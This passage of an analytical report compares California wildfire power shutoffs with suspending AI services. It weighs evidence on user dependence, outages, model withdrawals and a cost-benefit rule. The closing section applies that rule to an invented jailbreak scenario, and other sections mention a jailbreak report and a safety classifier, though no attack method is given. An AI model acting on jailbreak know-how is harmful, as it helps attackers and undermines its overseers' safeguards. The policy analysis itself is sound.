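The evidence on traffic lights is better, and it went against what the researchers expected. Harding and colleagues (2025) examined 104,627 crashes across all 58 Californian counties in autumn 2019. On days when a county had the most customers without power, the crash rate was 7% lower than on days without a shutoff (95% confidence interval 2% to 12%). People may have driven less or more carefully. When the researchers adjusted for freeway driving distance in the 41 counties with that data, the estimates changed little but were no longer statistically significant. The study suggests that users sometimes adapt to a shutoff in ways that offset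 part of the danger, but it does not show that dark junctions are safe, since a county's total can fall even if crashes at those junctions increase.

### Who bears the cost

Some places lose power repeatedly. Thompson, Furqan and Pescaroli (2026) found in *Evaluating investments in electricity resilience* that of 1,191 local circuits that utilities had cut off between 2018 and 2022, 168 lost power again in 2023 or 2024. The rate was 11% for circuits without physical upgrades and 41% for those where the utility had installed switches to isolate smaller sections. The switches are unlikely to have caused more shutoffs. Utilities probably installed them where the danger was greatest, and the study could not fully separate the effect of the switches from the effect of the danger. Burrows and colleagues found that a third of the neighbourhoods cut off between October 2021 and September 2024 lost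 power at least twice, and one lost it eight times.

Six of the 23 shutoffs in the study overlapped with hot weather of at least 32°C, when losing a fan or air conditioner is most dangerous. These six affected about 5,500 customers. In the affected neighbourhoods, 24% of residents were 65 or older, compared with 16% in places that had no shutoffs, and the share living in mobile homes was about three times as high. The study measured exposure to heat, not illness, and its data begin after the peak years of 2019 and 2020.

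Researchers disagree about whether shutoffs fall mainly on poorer people. Ptak, Radil and colleagues (2024), in *Coupling fire and energy in the Anthropocene*, compared the areas that PG&E cut off in 2019 with unaffected areas outside the territories of SCE and SDG&E. The affected areas had more residents over 65 (18.0% against 12.8%), more white residents and more households with incomes above $100,000. They had fewer Hispanic residents and households in poverty. Vilgalys, in a working paper covering 2013 to 2021, compared circuits within each utility. Two of the three utilities cut off circuits in poorer communities more often, and the results were similar after allowing for weather and population.

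Both findings can be true, because people near fire-prone hills may be better off than the average Californian while the poorer communities among them lose power more often. Location is also a poor guide to any one household's income. PSE Healthy Energy (2023) notes that utilities don't have to report the income of every household they cut off, so public data cannot show which low-income households lost power. The most consistent pattern is age. Older people were more common in the areas PG&E cut off, and they had more emergency visits on the worst days.

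The same outage also affects households very differently. One with solar panels and a battery may hardly notice it, while one without savings can lose a week's food and have nowhere else to go. In 2009, opponents of SDG&E's shutoff plan complained that it would reduce the risk of fires from the company's own lines, for which it might be liable, but increase other risks for which it would not be. Their point applies to any operator that can switch off a service, since it has less reason to avoid a shutoff if users bear most of the harm.

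### Batteries and community centres

After 2019, PG&E opened 245 community resource centres, where people can charge devices and get online, and gave out 6,500 portable batteries to low-income customers and those with medical needs, according to Utility Dive. That is about one battery for every twelve medically dependent accounts that the three utilities cut off in late 2019. Someone whose electric wheelchair or oxygen supply is running low may not be able to reach a centre.

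Ptak and colleagues report that PG&E offered free batteries only to customers who were eligible for the medical baseline programme and either lived in a designated high fire-threat district or had lost power in at least two shutoffs since 2020. A separate programme with similar conditions served people whose devices did not work with portable batteries. Two patients with the same machine could therefore get different help if only one of them lived in a designated district.

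The available figures count the equipment PG&E supplied but don't measure whether it kept anyone out of hospital. Both hospital studies end in 2019, before the company expanded these schemes, and neither recorded which patients had backup power. Researchers could use the eligibility rules to test the effect by comparing emergency visits among medical baseline customers who lost power in the same shutoff, some living just inside a fire-threat district and others just outside.

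## What users lose when an AI service is withdrawn

A power cut does the most harm to a minority of customers, such as people with lung disease whose oxygen machines need mains electricity. An operator considering suspending an AI service needs to know whether the service has similarly vulnerable users, and what would happen to them. Researchers have studied what people did when a regulator banned a chatbot, when servers failed, and when companies withdrew or altered a model that users had grown attached to. Most of these studies measured effects on the average user, so they are more useful for predicting how a suspension would affect ordinary work than for identifying the people it would hurt badly.

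### What makes a user dependent

Three things determine how far someone depends on a service: how badly its loss would affect them, how quickly they can find a substitute, and whether they know beforehand that they rely on it. People who know they rely on it can prepare, as a patient with a breathing machine can buy a battery.

A programmer who writes code with AI loses working time when the model is withdrawn, and may miss a deadline. Switching to another model usually takes minutes, so most programmers are inconvenienced but don't depend on any one model.

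A hospital may use software that listens to consultations and drafts the doctors' notes. If the software stops, doctors can write the notes themselves, and patients are unlikely to be harmed in the first hour. Problems build up over days if the hospital has booked extra patients because the software saves time. If the hospital doesn't know which company's model the software runs on, it also won't realise that a suspension is about to affect it.

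A security team might use a model to find flaws in its company's software before attackers do. If the model is withdrawn, the team's loss depends on whether an attacker finds one of those flaws in the meantime. Another model is a good substitute only if it can find the same flaws.

Someone attached to a companion chatbot can switch to another one immediately, but it won't have the character they miss. Their loss is mostly emotional, and there may be no substitute.

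People often misjudge how much they rely on AI. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied ten frequent users in South Korea, six of them students, who were asked to go four working days without ChatGPT or similar tools. They put tasks off, accepted lower standards in their writing, and were surprised by how long everything took. One said she would not have joined the study if she'd had a coding assignment that week, because she had never done one without ChatGPT. The study can't show how common this is, because it had only ten participants, all chosen for their heavy use.

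Programmers showed a similar reluctance in a productivity experiment by METR (2026), a research group that evaluates AI models. Between 30% and 50% of them kept some tasks out of the study because they did not want to do them without AI.

Surveys of how people expect to cope are therefore of limited use. In *Accuracy Standards for AI at Work vs. Personal Life* (2026), 15.3% of respondents expected a significant impact at work if AI and apps were unavailable, and 34.1% expected one in their personal lives. The question covered apps in general, including navigation and entertainment, so the personal figure probably overstates dependence on AI. The work figure may well be too low if other workers are as unaware of their dependence as the ten in South Korea.

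### Italy's ban on ChatGPT, spring 2023

On 31 March 2023, OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy after the country's data protection authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' personal data. The service returned on 28 April, after OpenAI added age checks and a way for users to object to the company training models on their data. Because the ban came without warning and applied only in Italy, researchers could treat it as a natural experiment and compare changes in Italians' work with changes in other Europeans' work over the same days.

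The early results came from GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) reported that the output of Italian programmers fell by around 50% in the first two working days and then recovered. This figure covers only releases (finished versions of a program that others can download) by programmers who listed an employer or other organisation. On a typical day only about 2.4% of these users made a release, and the paper's broader measures of output showed no clear change.

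The same two economists replaced that paper with a larger one. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) found no overall effect on the quantity or quality of output, although Italians closed fewer issues (bug reports and requests). *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) covered a much longer period and found a loss.

| Study | GitHub users | Countries compared with Italy | Period compared | Change in Italian output |
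|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023 | Over 8,000 | Austria, France | 2 working days before, 2 after | Releases down about 50% |
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024 | Over 36,000 | Austria, France, Spain | 4 working days before, 4 after | No significant overall change |
| Bonabi and colleagues, 2025 | 88,022 | France, Portugal | 8 weeks before, 4 of the ban, 4 after | Down 6.4% |

The different study periods probably explain much of the disagreement. Four working days just before Easter is very little time for a missing tool to slow down a software project. A four-month study is more likely to detect a slowdown, but its result is also more likely to be affected by other events that happened in one country and not the others. For a ban lasting a month, 6.4% is the more relevant estimate.

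The studies' findings on beginners also conflict. In the 2024 paper, Italians with newer GitHub accounts were about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two working days of the ban, possibly because ChatGPT's code was often wrong in 2023 and beginners struggled to spot the errors. Bonabi and colleagues found instead that beginners gained the most productivity from having ChatGPT.

Neither result shows what happens when programmers lose AI altogether, because GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that used OpenAI's technology, kept working in Italy throughout the ban. Kreitmeir and Raschky also found a jump in Google searches for virtual private networks, which can make a user appear to be in another country, and in the use of Tor, which hides where a user is connecting from. Many employers forbid such tools on work computers, so people probably got around the ban more easily at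 home.

In *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023) compared the share prices of Italian companies whose work ChatGPT could do or speed up with those of similar companies elsewhere in Europe. The exposed Italian companies lost around 9% of their value during the ban, and smaller and newer ones lost more, while the Italian market as a whole did not change significantly. Investors were probably worried about what Italian regulators would do next, since four weeks without a chatbot could hardly have caused so large a loss. The exposed companies' shares had not noticeably recovered two months after ChatGPT came back, which fits this explanation.

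*The impact of generative AI on information processing* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared financial analysts in Italy with foreign analysts who covered the same companies. During Italy's ban on ChatGPT, the Italian analysts issued fewer earnings forecasts, and forecasts became less accurate. The effect was larger among analysts whose earlier reports looked as if AI had helped write them, which makes it more likely that the ban was the cause.

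ChatGPT was four months old when Italy lost access to it, so people had had little time to reorganise their work around it.

### What happened to trading during outages

An unplanned outage resembles a suspension in that users get no notice and don't know when the service will return. In *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?*, Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025) studied how much investors relied on ChatGPT by examining eight major outages during US trading hours between February and August 2023, which lasted from 18 minutes to four hours. During these outages, trading volume fell by roughly 10% of its average level.

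Trading declined only about half an hour after a ChatGPT outage began, according to Chong in *Generative AI and the stock market*, an article from Singapore Management University. The delay suggests that investors used ChatGPT to digest information before deciding, since volume would have dropped at once if it had been placing trades. The decline was sharper among institutional investors and for companies that had published news that day.

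Lin compared this with earlier research on power cuts, in which share turnover fell by 3% to 7% on the first full day of a cut affecting 0.5% of US electricity customers. The ChatGPT outages could affect every investor who used the service, rather than a small fraction of them, so the comparison doesn't show that ChatGPT mattered more to investors than electricity.

It is also unclear how much a missed trade costs. Somebody who waits two hours to buy shares may lose nothing. Sheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) estimated in *Generative AI and Asset Management* that hedge funds using generative AI earned 3–5% more a year, after adjusting for risk, than hedge funds that did not. They used ChatGPT outages to check that AI was responsible, and found no significant gain for other kinds of fund. An outage can therefore cost some professionals money, but this is very different from harming a user who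 depends on the service.

Researchers could now repeat the trading study with many more users and outages. Downdetector, a website where people report faults, received 314,996 reports about Claude in the first quarter of 2026 and about 68,000 about ChatGPT on 2 December 2025, according to ICT Business' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows*. These reports would help researchers date the outages, but they don't measure how much work people lost.

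### Programmers without Fable 5

The Fable suspension let researchers test what programmers lose when the best model is withdrawn but the next best remains available. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) followed 297 GitHub users who had worked with Fable 5 in its first three days and compared them with 8,908 who had used Opus 4.8 but never Fable 5. Fable 5 had scored about 11 percentage points higher than Opus 4.8 on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of how well models solve software problems.

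The outcome was the share of pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) that were merged, or accepted, within seven days. While Fable 5 was available, it wrote or helped write 82.3% of the 297 users' pull requests, judging by the model named in each one. During the suspension, its share fell to 0.9%, and Opus 4.8 accounted for 74.6%.

The merge rate was only 1.4 percentage points higher with Fable 5 than without it, with a 95% confidence interval of −1.4 to 4.3 points. Users also kept up their pace, each opening 4.8 pull requests a day before Fable 5 came out, 5.0 while it was suspended and 5.2 after it returned.

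This is good evidence that the suspension did not stop programmers from finishing their work, but weak evidence that it did them no harm. Even before Fable 5 appeared, they merged 92.7% of their pull requests within a week, which left little room for improvement. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, 95% of the merges were by the person who had written the request, so a merge mostly shows that the programmer was satisfied. If someone needed an extra evening to get the same change working with Opus 4.8, the merge rate would not show it.

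Hua suggests that programmers mostly give AI tasks that the older model can already do. If so, the loss would fall on the minority with harder tasks. The data contain a faint sign of such an uneven loss. When Hua included every pull request and weighted each programmer equally, so that the most prolific no longer dominated, having Fable 5 raised the merge rate by 3.6 points, which was barely statistically significant. But this was the only significant result among Hua's many alternative calculations, so it may be chance.

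When Fable 5 came back, only 26.9% of these users' pull requests named it. Some users may have found Opus 4.8 good enough. Price is another possible explanation, because Anthropic at first let subscribers spend only half of their weekly allowance on Fable 5 and planned to charge separately for it afterwards.

For some users, part of the loss continued after the suspension ended, because the restored model was slightly less useful than the one Anthropic had withdrawn. The new safety classifier flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, and passed them to Opus 4.8.

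### What security teams said they had lost

Security teams had more reason than most programmers to want the strongest model. On 14 June, two days after the order, more than a hundred cybersecurity and technology executives from companies including Adobe, Zoom and Google wrote to the Commerce Secretary and the National Cyber Director asking the government to lift it. "This action has taken the best models away from defenders," they wrote, as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026). They also complained of market uncertainty and said they saw no real risk that justified the order.

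Camille Stewart Gloster, a consultant and former deputy national cyber director, said many companies with access to Mythos had been using it to find vulnerabilities and test their defences. She thought they had only a limited time to do this before attackers made full use of similar models, and that the suspension shortened that time. She also warned that a broad restriction could slow repairs and push people towards workarounds that are harder to observe.

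Governments outside the United States lost access too. The European Commission had recently gained access to Anthropic's latest models, and told the Financial Times that they offered significant benefits for cyberdefence but also raised serious security concerns. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who runs a security research centre at Georgetown University, said in the same report (published in The Irish Times as *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models*) that allies were supposed to be using the technology for cyberdefence at that moment.

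These people know the field, but many of them also had an interest in getting the models back. None cited a vulnerability that a team missed or an attack that succeeded because of the suspension, though after only a few days they could hardly have done so.

Anthropic found that weaker models could do everything in Amazon's jailbreak report. If that is right, defenders could have used those models for the same tasks, so the loss looks smaller. The executives' case is stronger for Mythos 5, which Anthropic described as better than any other model at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Mythos 5 users could test that case by counting the serious flaws they found and repaired in the weeks before, during and after the suspension, and recording which model they used to find each one.

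### Two weeks with no AI assistant

In every case so far, people could use another model. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) removed that option in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*. They randomly assigned 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either one day or two weeks, using software that blocked more than thirty assistants.

The two groups did not differ significantly in how much time they reported working. Those who went two weeks without AI became slightly less lonely, by about a tenth of a standard deviation, and saw more people in person. Some of them had begun asking friends or colleagues the questions they would normally have asked a chatbot. The difference in loneliness remained two weeks after the experiment ended.

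An operator should be careful about taking comfort from this, because someone who works the same hours with a slower method finishes less. More importantly, the experiment included only people who were willing to give up AI for $40 a week. Anyone who could not do their job without it, or who relied on it through a mental health crisis, had good reason not to take part. The experiment therefore excluded the dependent users an operator most needs to know about.

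Losing AI can also leave people worse off than if they had never had it. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave some participants an AI assistant for a series of fraction problems, removed it without warning, and had everyone solve three more problems alone. Those who had used AI solved 57% of these problems, while those who had worked unaided throughout solved 74%.

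The first experiment was flawed because the researchers removed people who could not do basic fractions, but participants with an AI assistant could avoid removal by copying its answers, which left more weak participants in the AI group. A second experiment tested everyone beforehand, and the gap shrank, with the AI group solving 71% of problems and the group without AI solving 77%. Participants who said they had mostly asked the assistant for answers solved 65%, while those who had asked for hints did about as well as people without AI.

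The sessions lasted about a quarter of an hour, so the results can't show how much skill someone loses over years of use or how quickly it returns. But they suggest that the same suspension would hurt some users more than others with the same job, depending on whether they had used the model to learn or to avoid learning.

### Losing a companion

Companies have changed or withdrawn companion chatbots several times, and users have reacted much more strongly than programmers did to the loss of Fable 5. In 2023 Replika, an app that gives each user an AI companion, removed erotic role-play without notice. Roughly half of its users had designated their companion as a romantic partner, according to *Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026). Users wrote that their companions had been "lobotomized", and some reported suicidal thoughts.

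*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (2024) treated the change as a natural experiment. It proposed that users would feel their companion had become someone else and mourn it as they might a person. A Harvard Business School working paper, summarised in *Alignment Is Not Enough*, reported that the share of posts related to mental health on Replika's 60,000-member Reddit forum rose from 0.13% to 0.65% after the update.

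That is a fivefold increase, but still fewer than one post in 150. The figure also counts posts rather than people, and one distressed person may write many posts while another writes none. It is good evidence that the update upset people, but it does not show how many became ill or for how long.

In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as the default model in ChatGPT. Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, strongly enough that OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying users. Early in 2026 OpenAI announced that in February it would also remove GPT-4o from its API, the connection through which other companies' software uses a model.

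Many users described the loss as a bereavement. *The GPT-4o Shock Emotional Attachment to AI Models* (2025), which collected comments in Japanese and English, quotes a Japanese user who "cried all morning". Other commenters complained only that the new model reasoned badly. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) includes a user who credited GPT-4o with saving them from anxiety and depression, and another who believed their companion, Rui, existed only in that model.

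Users protested out of anger as well as grief. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) sorted about 57,000 posts by theme. About 15% covered people's experiences with GPT-4o, and a similar share covered OpenAI's response and whether users could trust the company. Others criticised the short notice and the lack of a good replacement. An operator may be able to prevent some of this anger by handling a withdrawal better, even if it can't prevent the grief.

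A post written on the day a companion disappears can show grief, but not lasting harm. To show lasting harm, researchers would have to follow the same people for months, measure their depression or anxiety in a standard way, and compare them with similar people who had kept their companion. None of these studies of Replika and GPT-4o did this. According to *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), no research published before 2026 had tested even the claim that the newer models were colder.

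The lack of such evidence does not show that everyone recovers. A person who used GPT-4o to get through episodes of depression may have lost something closer to treatment than entertainment, and would count as a dependent user if they had nobody else to turn to. Such users are also hard to find afterwards, because someone who is seriously unwell may stop posting.

Attachment can also make a suspension harder to maintain. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* cites a researcher's warning that users may actively oppose the withdrawal of a model that is very good at responding to their emotions. OpenAI soon gave way to users over GPT-4o, which it was replacing as a matter of product planning. It might have found it harder to refuse them if it had withdrawn the model because of a danger it could not fully explain in public.

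### If a service with a billion users stopped

ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users by early 2026, according to OpenAI figures reported by ICT Business. Nobody has switched off an AI service of that size for weeks, and users' losses in smaller cases can't simply be scaled up.

Substitutes would be scarcer if ChatGPT were withdrawn. When Fable 5 was withdrawn, its users moved to Opus 4.8, which had the capacity to take them. If hundreds of millions of people moved to ChatGPT's competitors in one day, those services might slow down or limit access, which would also hurt their existing customers. Hua's study could not have detected such an effect even on a small scale, because its comparison group used Opus 4.8 throughout and a slowdown would have affected both groups and cancelled out.

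In the experiment by Zhao and colleagues, participants could ask a friend or colleague for help, and that person could still use ChatGPT to find the answer. In a general suspension, the friend or colleague would lose the service too, and might have several other people asking for help.

Products built on the model would also stop working unless their makers had arranged a fallback. A hospital's note-taking software or a company's customer service line could fail for people who have never used a chatbot. Studies that recruit ChatGPT users, or track programmers who name the model they used, leave these people out.

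Rare harms would also affect many people. Suppose one user in 10,000 would be seriously harmed by losing ChatGPT at short notice (an illustrative figure, since no study has measured the real one). Among 900 million users, that would be 90,000 people, slightly more than the number of medically dependent accounts that California's utilities cut off in late 2019. An experiment with 625 volunteers would most likely include none of them.

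The evidence is more reassuring for a suspension like that of June 2026. When a provider withdraws one new model for a few weeks but keeps a nearly equal one running, most people who use the withdrawn model for work can carry on. The 6.4% loss among Italian programmers is better read as the minimum loss when a whole service is withdrawn, because those programmers could still use Copilot or get around the ban, and they had been using ChatGPT for only a few months.

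## Weighing the harm of stopping against the harm of continuing

A suspension is certain to cost users something, while the disaster it is meant to prevent would often not have happened anyway. An operator can still compare the two by multiplying the size of the disaster by its likelihood. This gives a simple rule, which is to suspend the service when

(p − q) × L > C + D

The letters stand for:

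- p, the chance of the disaster over a given period if the service keeps running
- q, the chance of the same disaster over the same period if the service stops
- L, the loss if the disaster happens
- C, the cost to users of losing the service
- D, the displaced risk, here the expected harm from other dangers that the suspension creates

If a disaster would cost $1 billion and a suspension would cut the chance of it from 3% to 1%, the suspension reduces the expected loss by $20 million. It is worthwhile if C and D total less than that.

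A high p does not justify a suspension if q is nearly as high. Counting the same harm in both q and D would make a suspension look worse than it is. A wildfire started by a candle in a blacked-out house belongs in q, because it is the disaster the utility was trying to prevent, while carbon monoxide poisoning from a generator belongs in D.

An operator who leaves the service on today can still stop it tomorrow, when more may be known. The value of waiting, V, is what the operator could expect to gain by leaving the service on a little longer and then deciding. Stopping now is right only if (p − q) × L is greater than C + D + V. Waiting also has disadvantages, including less time to warn people. PG&E's *Public Safety Power Shutoff Post-Event Report for July 15, 2026* (2026) describes an "inherent tradeoff" between acting on early forecasts and waiting for more certain ones. In that event,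 the weather changed so quickly that PG&E chose the areas to cut off too late to give its public safety partners the usual first notice of 48 to 72 hours.

### The two tests of 2009

California's utility regulator has required this kind of comparison since 2009, without prescribing a formula. That September, it refused to approve San Diego Gas & Electric's power shutoff plan because the company had not shown that the benefits outweighed the costs, burdens and risks to the people cut off (CPUC, *Decision Denying Without Prejudice San Diego Gas & Electric Company's Application*, 2009).

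CPUC's *Review of SDG&E's Power Shut-Off Plan* explains that SDG&E had to show that its plan would reduce the total number of wildfires starting in dangerous weather, and that the benefits would exceed the harm. The first requirement is roughly that p is greater than q, and the second is that the difference is large enough.

SDG&E failed the first test because shutting off power lines, though it would prevent nearly all the fires they start, could lead people to start others. On 22 October 2007, the plan would have left about 90,000 people without electricity for roughly a day, and the CPUC expected them to light tens of thousands of candles, lanterns, camp stoves and barbecues. Power lines started only about 3% of wildfires in Southern California, so a rise of about 3% in wildfires from other causes would cancel out the fires prevented by the shutoff.

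SDG&E replied that a shutoff would also stop fires from electrical appliances, such as the 1,058 that clothes dryers had started across California in five years. The CPUC answered that people would dry their clothes earlier or later, perhaps in a rush just before the power went off. The company also pointed out that its network already had more than 5,000 outages a year, and the plan would add only one or two. But the average customer lost less than two hours of power a year, and the planned shutoffs would last 12 to 72 hours. People who don't use their generators during a short outage probably would during a long one.

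The regulator concluded that the plan would more likely than not increase the number of fires. This was plausible, but nobody had measured it. The 3% figure is also an average over all weather, whereas a shutoff targets the days when lines are most likely to fail. And the number of fires is a poor measure of damage, because a barbecue fire put out in ten minutes counts the same as one that burns down a town. Power lines have caused about half of California's most destructive fires.

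The CPUC had a stronger argument about fires that start in other ways. The Witch Fire began near the town of Ramona at 12:35 pm on 21 October 2007. The power was still on at 9:14 pm, when residents received automated calls telling them to evacuate, so they could answer the phone and find their way out. Under SDG&E's plan, Ramona would have lost power at 8:58 pm, which could have left some of them in the dark without a working telephone.

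### Working through the figures

SDG&E shut off power on 14 days in about eight years, affecting an average of 9,475 customers for 13 hours each day. That comes to about 1.7 million customer-hours without power. Adding up the affected areas individually gives nearly 1.8 million, of which 61% fall on two days, 21 and 22 October 2007.

The benefit of shutoffs is even more concentrated. SDG&E's lines were linked to 13 wind-related fires between August 2003 and early 2009. According to the CPUC, the company was confident that all five of its shutoff conditions had been met in three of them. One burned a single acre. The Rice Fire destroyed 240 homes. The Guejito Fire merged with the Witch Fire, and those two destroyed 440 homes and killed two people. SDG&E lacked the data to say whether the conditions had been met in the other ten, but it accepted that the plan would not have prevented the Witch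 Fire, which started hours before the power would have gone off.

Excluding those two days in October 2007, the plan would have caused about 690,000 customer-hours of outages and prevented one known fire, which burned one acre. If they are included, whether the plan is worthwhile depends on how much of the damage it would have prevented, how often such a firestorm occurs, and how much an hour of electricity is worth. The plan is worthwhile if an hour without power costs a customer less than the break-even value in the table. These values are based on homes worth $500,000 each and exclude deaths, other property and displaced risk.

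| Fires assumed to be prevented | Homes saved | Break-even value if such a firestorm comes every 8 years | Break-even value if it comes every 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rice | 240 | $68 | $27 |
| Rice and all of Guejito–Witch | 680 | $194 | $75 |

The second row is an upper limit because the Witch Fire would have started anyway. If each outage lasted two days, Michael Wara's estimates for October 2019 imply that an hour without power costs from about $2 per customer, counting only households, to about $70 with small businesses included. The plan is worthwhile in every case shown at $2 an hour, but at $70 it is worthwhile only if it would have prevented the whole Guejito–Witch fire. The 2009 record doesn't contain enough information to determine which figure to use.

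The CPUC gave SDG&E no credit for either large fire because it was still investigating their causes. That was proper for a regulator that might later have to penalise the company, but it left almost all of the benefit out of the calculation.

### A company weighs the harm it pays for

SDG&E's opponents had complained that the company might be liable for fires from its own lines but not for the dangers a shutoff created. In terms of the rule, a company that pays for L but not for C or D has a reason to cut the power whenever p is greater than q, no matter how little it gains or how much its customers lose.

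The company replied that its plan was meant to protect the public and was not based on costs and benefits. It also offered to open shelters and to give $250 debit cards to low-income and medical baseline customers, without charging its other customers for that year's costs.

Under these offers, SDG&E would have borne a small part of C. But when the company argued that a typical shutoff would be less disruptive than a firestorm, it left out how unlikely a typical shutoff was to prevent one. The regulator also rejected the company's request to change the terms of its service, concluding in CPUC's *Electric Tariff Rule 14* that the main purpose appeared to be to let the company carry out the plan without liability to customers or others.

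In the Los Angeles Times' *PUC rejects San Diego utility's plan to turn off power*, Dianne Jacob, who chaired San Diego County's Board of Supervisors, called the plan a diversion from the company's failure to take known safety measures. A shutoff can be cheaper for a utility than replacing its poles, even when the total cost to everyone is higher.

An AI provider loses revenue and customers as soon as it suspends a model, while other people may bear most of the harm if someone misuses it. A provider in that position would tend to suspend models too rarely.

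### Burden of proof and last resort

SDG&E could still cut power in an emergency after the 2009 refusal, because the regulator accepted that state law already allowed a utility to do so without permission if safety required it. A disability rights group then asked for customers to receive warning and help in such cases. CPUC's *Decision Granting Petition to Modify Decision 09-09-030 and Adopting Fire Safety Requirements* (2012) granted that request and set out how the regulator would judge an emergency shutoff afterwards.

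The regulator would start from a "strong presumption" that the power should stay on. San Diego Gas & Electric (SDG&E) would have to prove that the shutoff was necessary and, within ten business days of its end, report every factor it had considered. The burden of proof determines who loses when the evidence is inconclusive. In 2009 SDG&E had to prove its case before it could use its shutoff plan, but in 2012 it was allowed to act first in an emergency and prove its case later, because only the company knew its equipment well enough to decide in real time.

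The CPUC also required that a shutoff be a last resort. This is stricter than requiring that the benefits outweigh the harms, because a shutoff can pass that test and still be wrong if a less disruptive measure would remove most of the danger. The commission gave the example of fast-trip equipment, set to keep a line off after a fault until crews have inspected it. Its staff thought this might have prevented the Witch Fire. So p in the rule should be the chance of disaster with every reasonable alternative already in place.

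In July 2018 the regulator applied the 2012 requirements to all of California's investor-owned utilities, and told them to report even shutoffs they had warned of but not carried out. The May 2019 guidelines repeated that shutoffs were a last resort, and required each report to explain how the utility had decided that the benefit of a shutoff outweighed the risks to public safety.

### What the utilities had weighed in 2019

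The regulator's safety staff looked for those explanations in the reports on the shutoffs of late 2019 and found no comprehensive list of the dangers the utilities had considered. According to local energy providers, PG&E had counted only the customers who would lose power, including medical and critical customers. The Utility Reform Network (TURN), a consumer group, used its right to request documents and concluded that neither PG&E nor SDG&E had done a cost-benefit analysis or had any working papers for one.

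The companies disputed the accusations. SCE called them "meritless" and said it had worked with county emergency offices to identify the dangers. SDG&E said it had balanced the risk of fire against inconvenience and hardship. PG&E suggested the problem was only one of reporting. The companies also said they'd had too little time to prepare. The CPUC rejected this because it had been telling utilities to weigh these harms for a decade.

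The proposed decision put to the commissioners in June 2021 found TURN's analysis particularly persuasive. It concluded that all three companies had largely failed to identify or weigh the dangers of a shutoff, including obvious ones to schoolchildren and people who depend on electricity for medical reasons. The final decision, D.21-06-014, adopted on 3 June, found that the utilities had in certain respects failed in their legal duty to promote safety, according to *CPUC Issues Final Decision on 2019 PSPS Shutoff Events* (2021) by CSAC, the association that represents California's counties. It also ordered the utilities to give up some revenue, which makes them bear a little more of the cost of a shutoff.

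The shutoffs may still have been justified. A company can be right to cut the power even if it never weighs the harm, especially when the wind is strong enough. The CPUC's proposed text said only that there may have been more shutoffs than necessary, and that better analysis might have made them more targeted.

It is also difficult to check whether utilities now treat shutoffs as a last resort. Southern California Edison carried out 8 in 2023, 20 in 2024 and 14 in 2025, and blames extreme weather for the larger number of customers cut off each time. A regulator cannot tell from the counts alone whether weather is the whole explanation. Utilities must also describe the alternatives they considered. After a shutoff in June 2025, PG&E (2025) reported that measures such as trimming more vegetation would not have reduced the risk enough. It repeated that sentence word for word in its July 2026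 report, about a different storm in different conditions. The conclusion may have been correct both times, but a regulator cannot tell from the repeated sentence.

### PG&E's risk-benefit tool

PG&E now uses a computer model to compare the two harms before each shutoff. For every circuit it might switch off, the model calculates the ratio of the wildfire harm avoided to the harm of the outage. A ratio above one supports cutting the power.

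To estimate the harm from a wildfire, the company simulates how a fire from that circuit would spread over eight hours. It converts the number of people in the fire's path into expected deaths, and the number of buildings into a financial cost. To estimate the harm from an outage, it multiplies the number of customers affected by the expected length of the outage. It converts the result into expected deaths using a rate estimated from its earlier shutoffs and from large blackouts, such as the 2003 blackout in the north-eastern United States. It then adds the lost service and the financial cost, giving extra weight to medical baseline and other critical customers.

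According to PG&E, all 24 local circuits under consideration on 15 July 2026 passed. One of two high-voltage lines did not, but it served no customers directly and lay outside the high-risk area. In the end PG&E switched off 16 of the local circuits and cut power to 5,186 customers, including 151 medical baseline customers. Its crews found no wind damage or hazards on the lines afterwards.

This is much more than any utility could show in 2019, but the test may be too easy to pass. The inputs that PG&E lists for the ratio do not include the chance that the circuit will start a fire. The company estimates that chance earlier, when it selects the circuits to consider. If the ratio leaves it out, the tool compares the harm of the outage with the damage from a fire that has already started. A circuit with only a 1% chance of starting a fire might then score 20 when its true ratio is 0.2.

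The tool can also do little to prevent a shutoff. PG&E runs it after choosing which circuits might lose power, and the meteorologist in charge can recommend a shutoff even if the ratio is below one. The company reasons that an eight-hour simulation can greatly understate a fire that burns for days. That is a fair point, but it only supports cutting the power.

### The rule applied to an AI model

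Suppose a company discovers a jailbreak in a model with 10 million users and needs 30 days to fix it. The jailbreak could help someone carry out an attack that would cost $10 billion. This example has two versions, one where no other model can give the same help and one where several can. All the numbers are invented.

| | Only this model can help | Other models can help too |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the attack if the model stays on (p) | 1% | 1% |
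| Chance if it is suspended (q) | 0.1% | 0.8% |
| Expected loss avoided, (p − q) × L | $90 million | $20 million |
| Cost to users (C) | $30 million | $15 million |
| Displaced risk (D) | $10 million | $10 million |
| Result | Suspend | Keep running |

The ability to switch models halves the harm that the suspension does to users, but it cuts the suspension's benefit by more than three-quarters, because attackers can switch too. The suspension would be worthwhile only if it cut the chance of an attack by at least 0.25 percentage points, and it cuts that chance by only 0.2 points.

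If Anthropic was right that weaker models could do everything described in Amazon's report, that jailbreak belongs in the right-hand column. The government's fear about foreign military intelligence is harder to place without knowing what it was based on.

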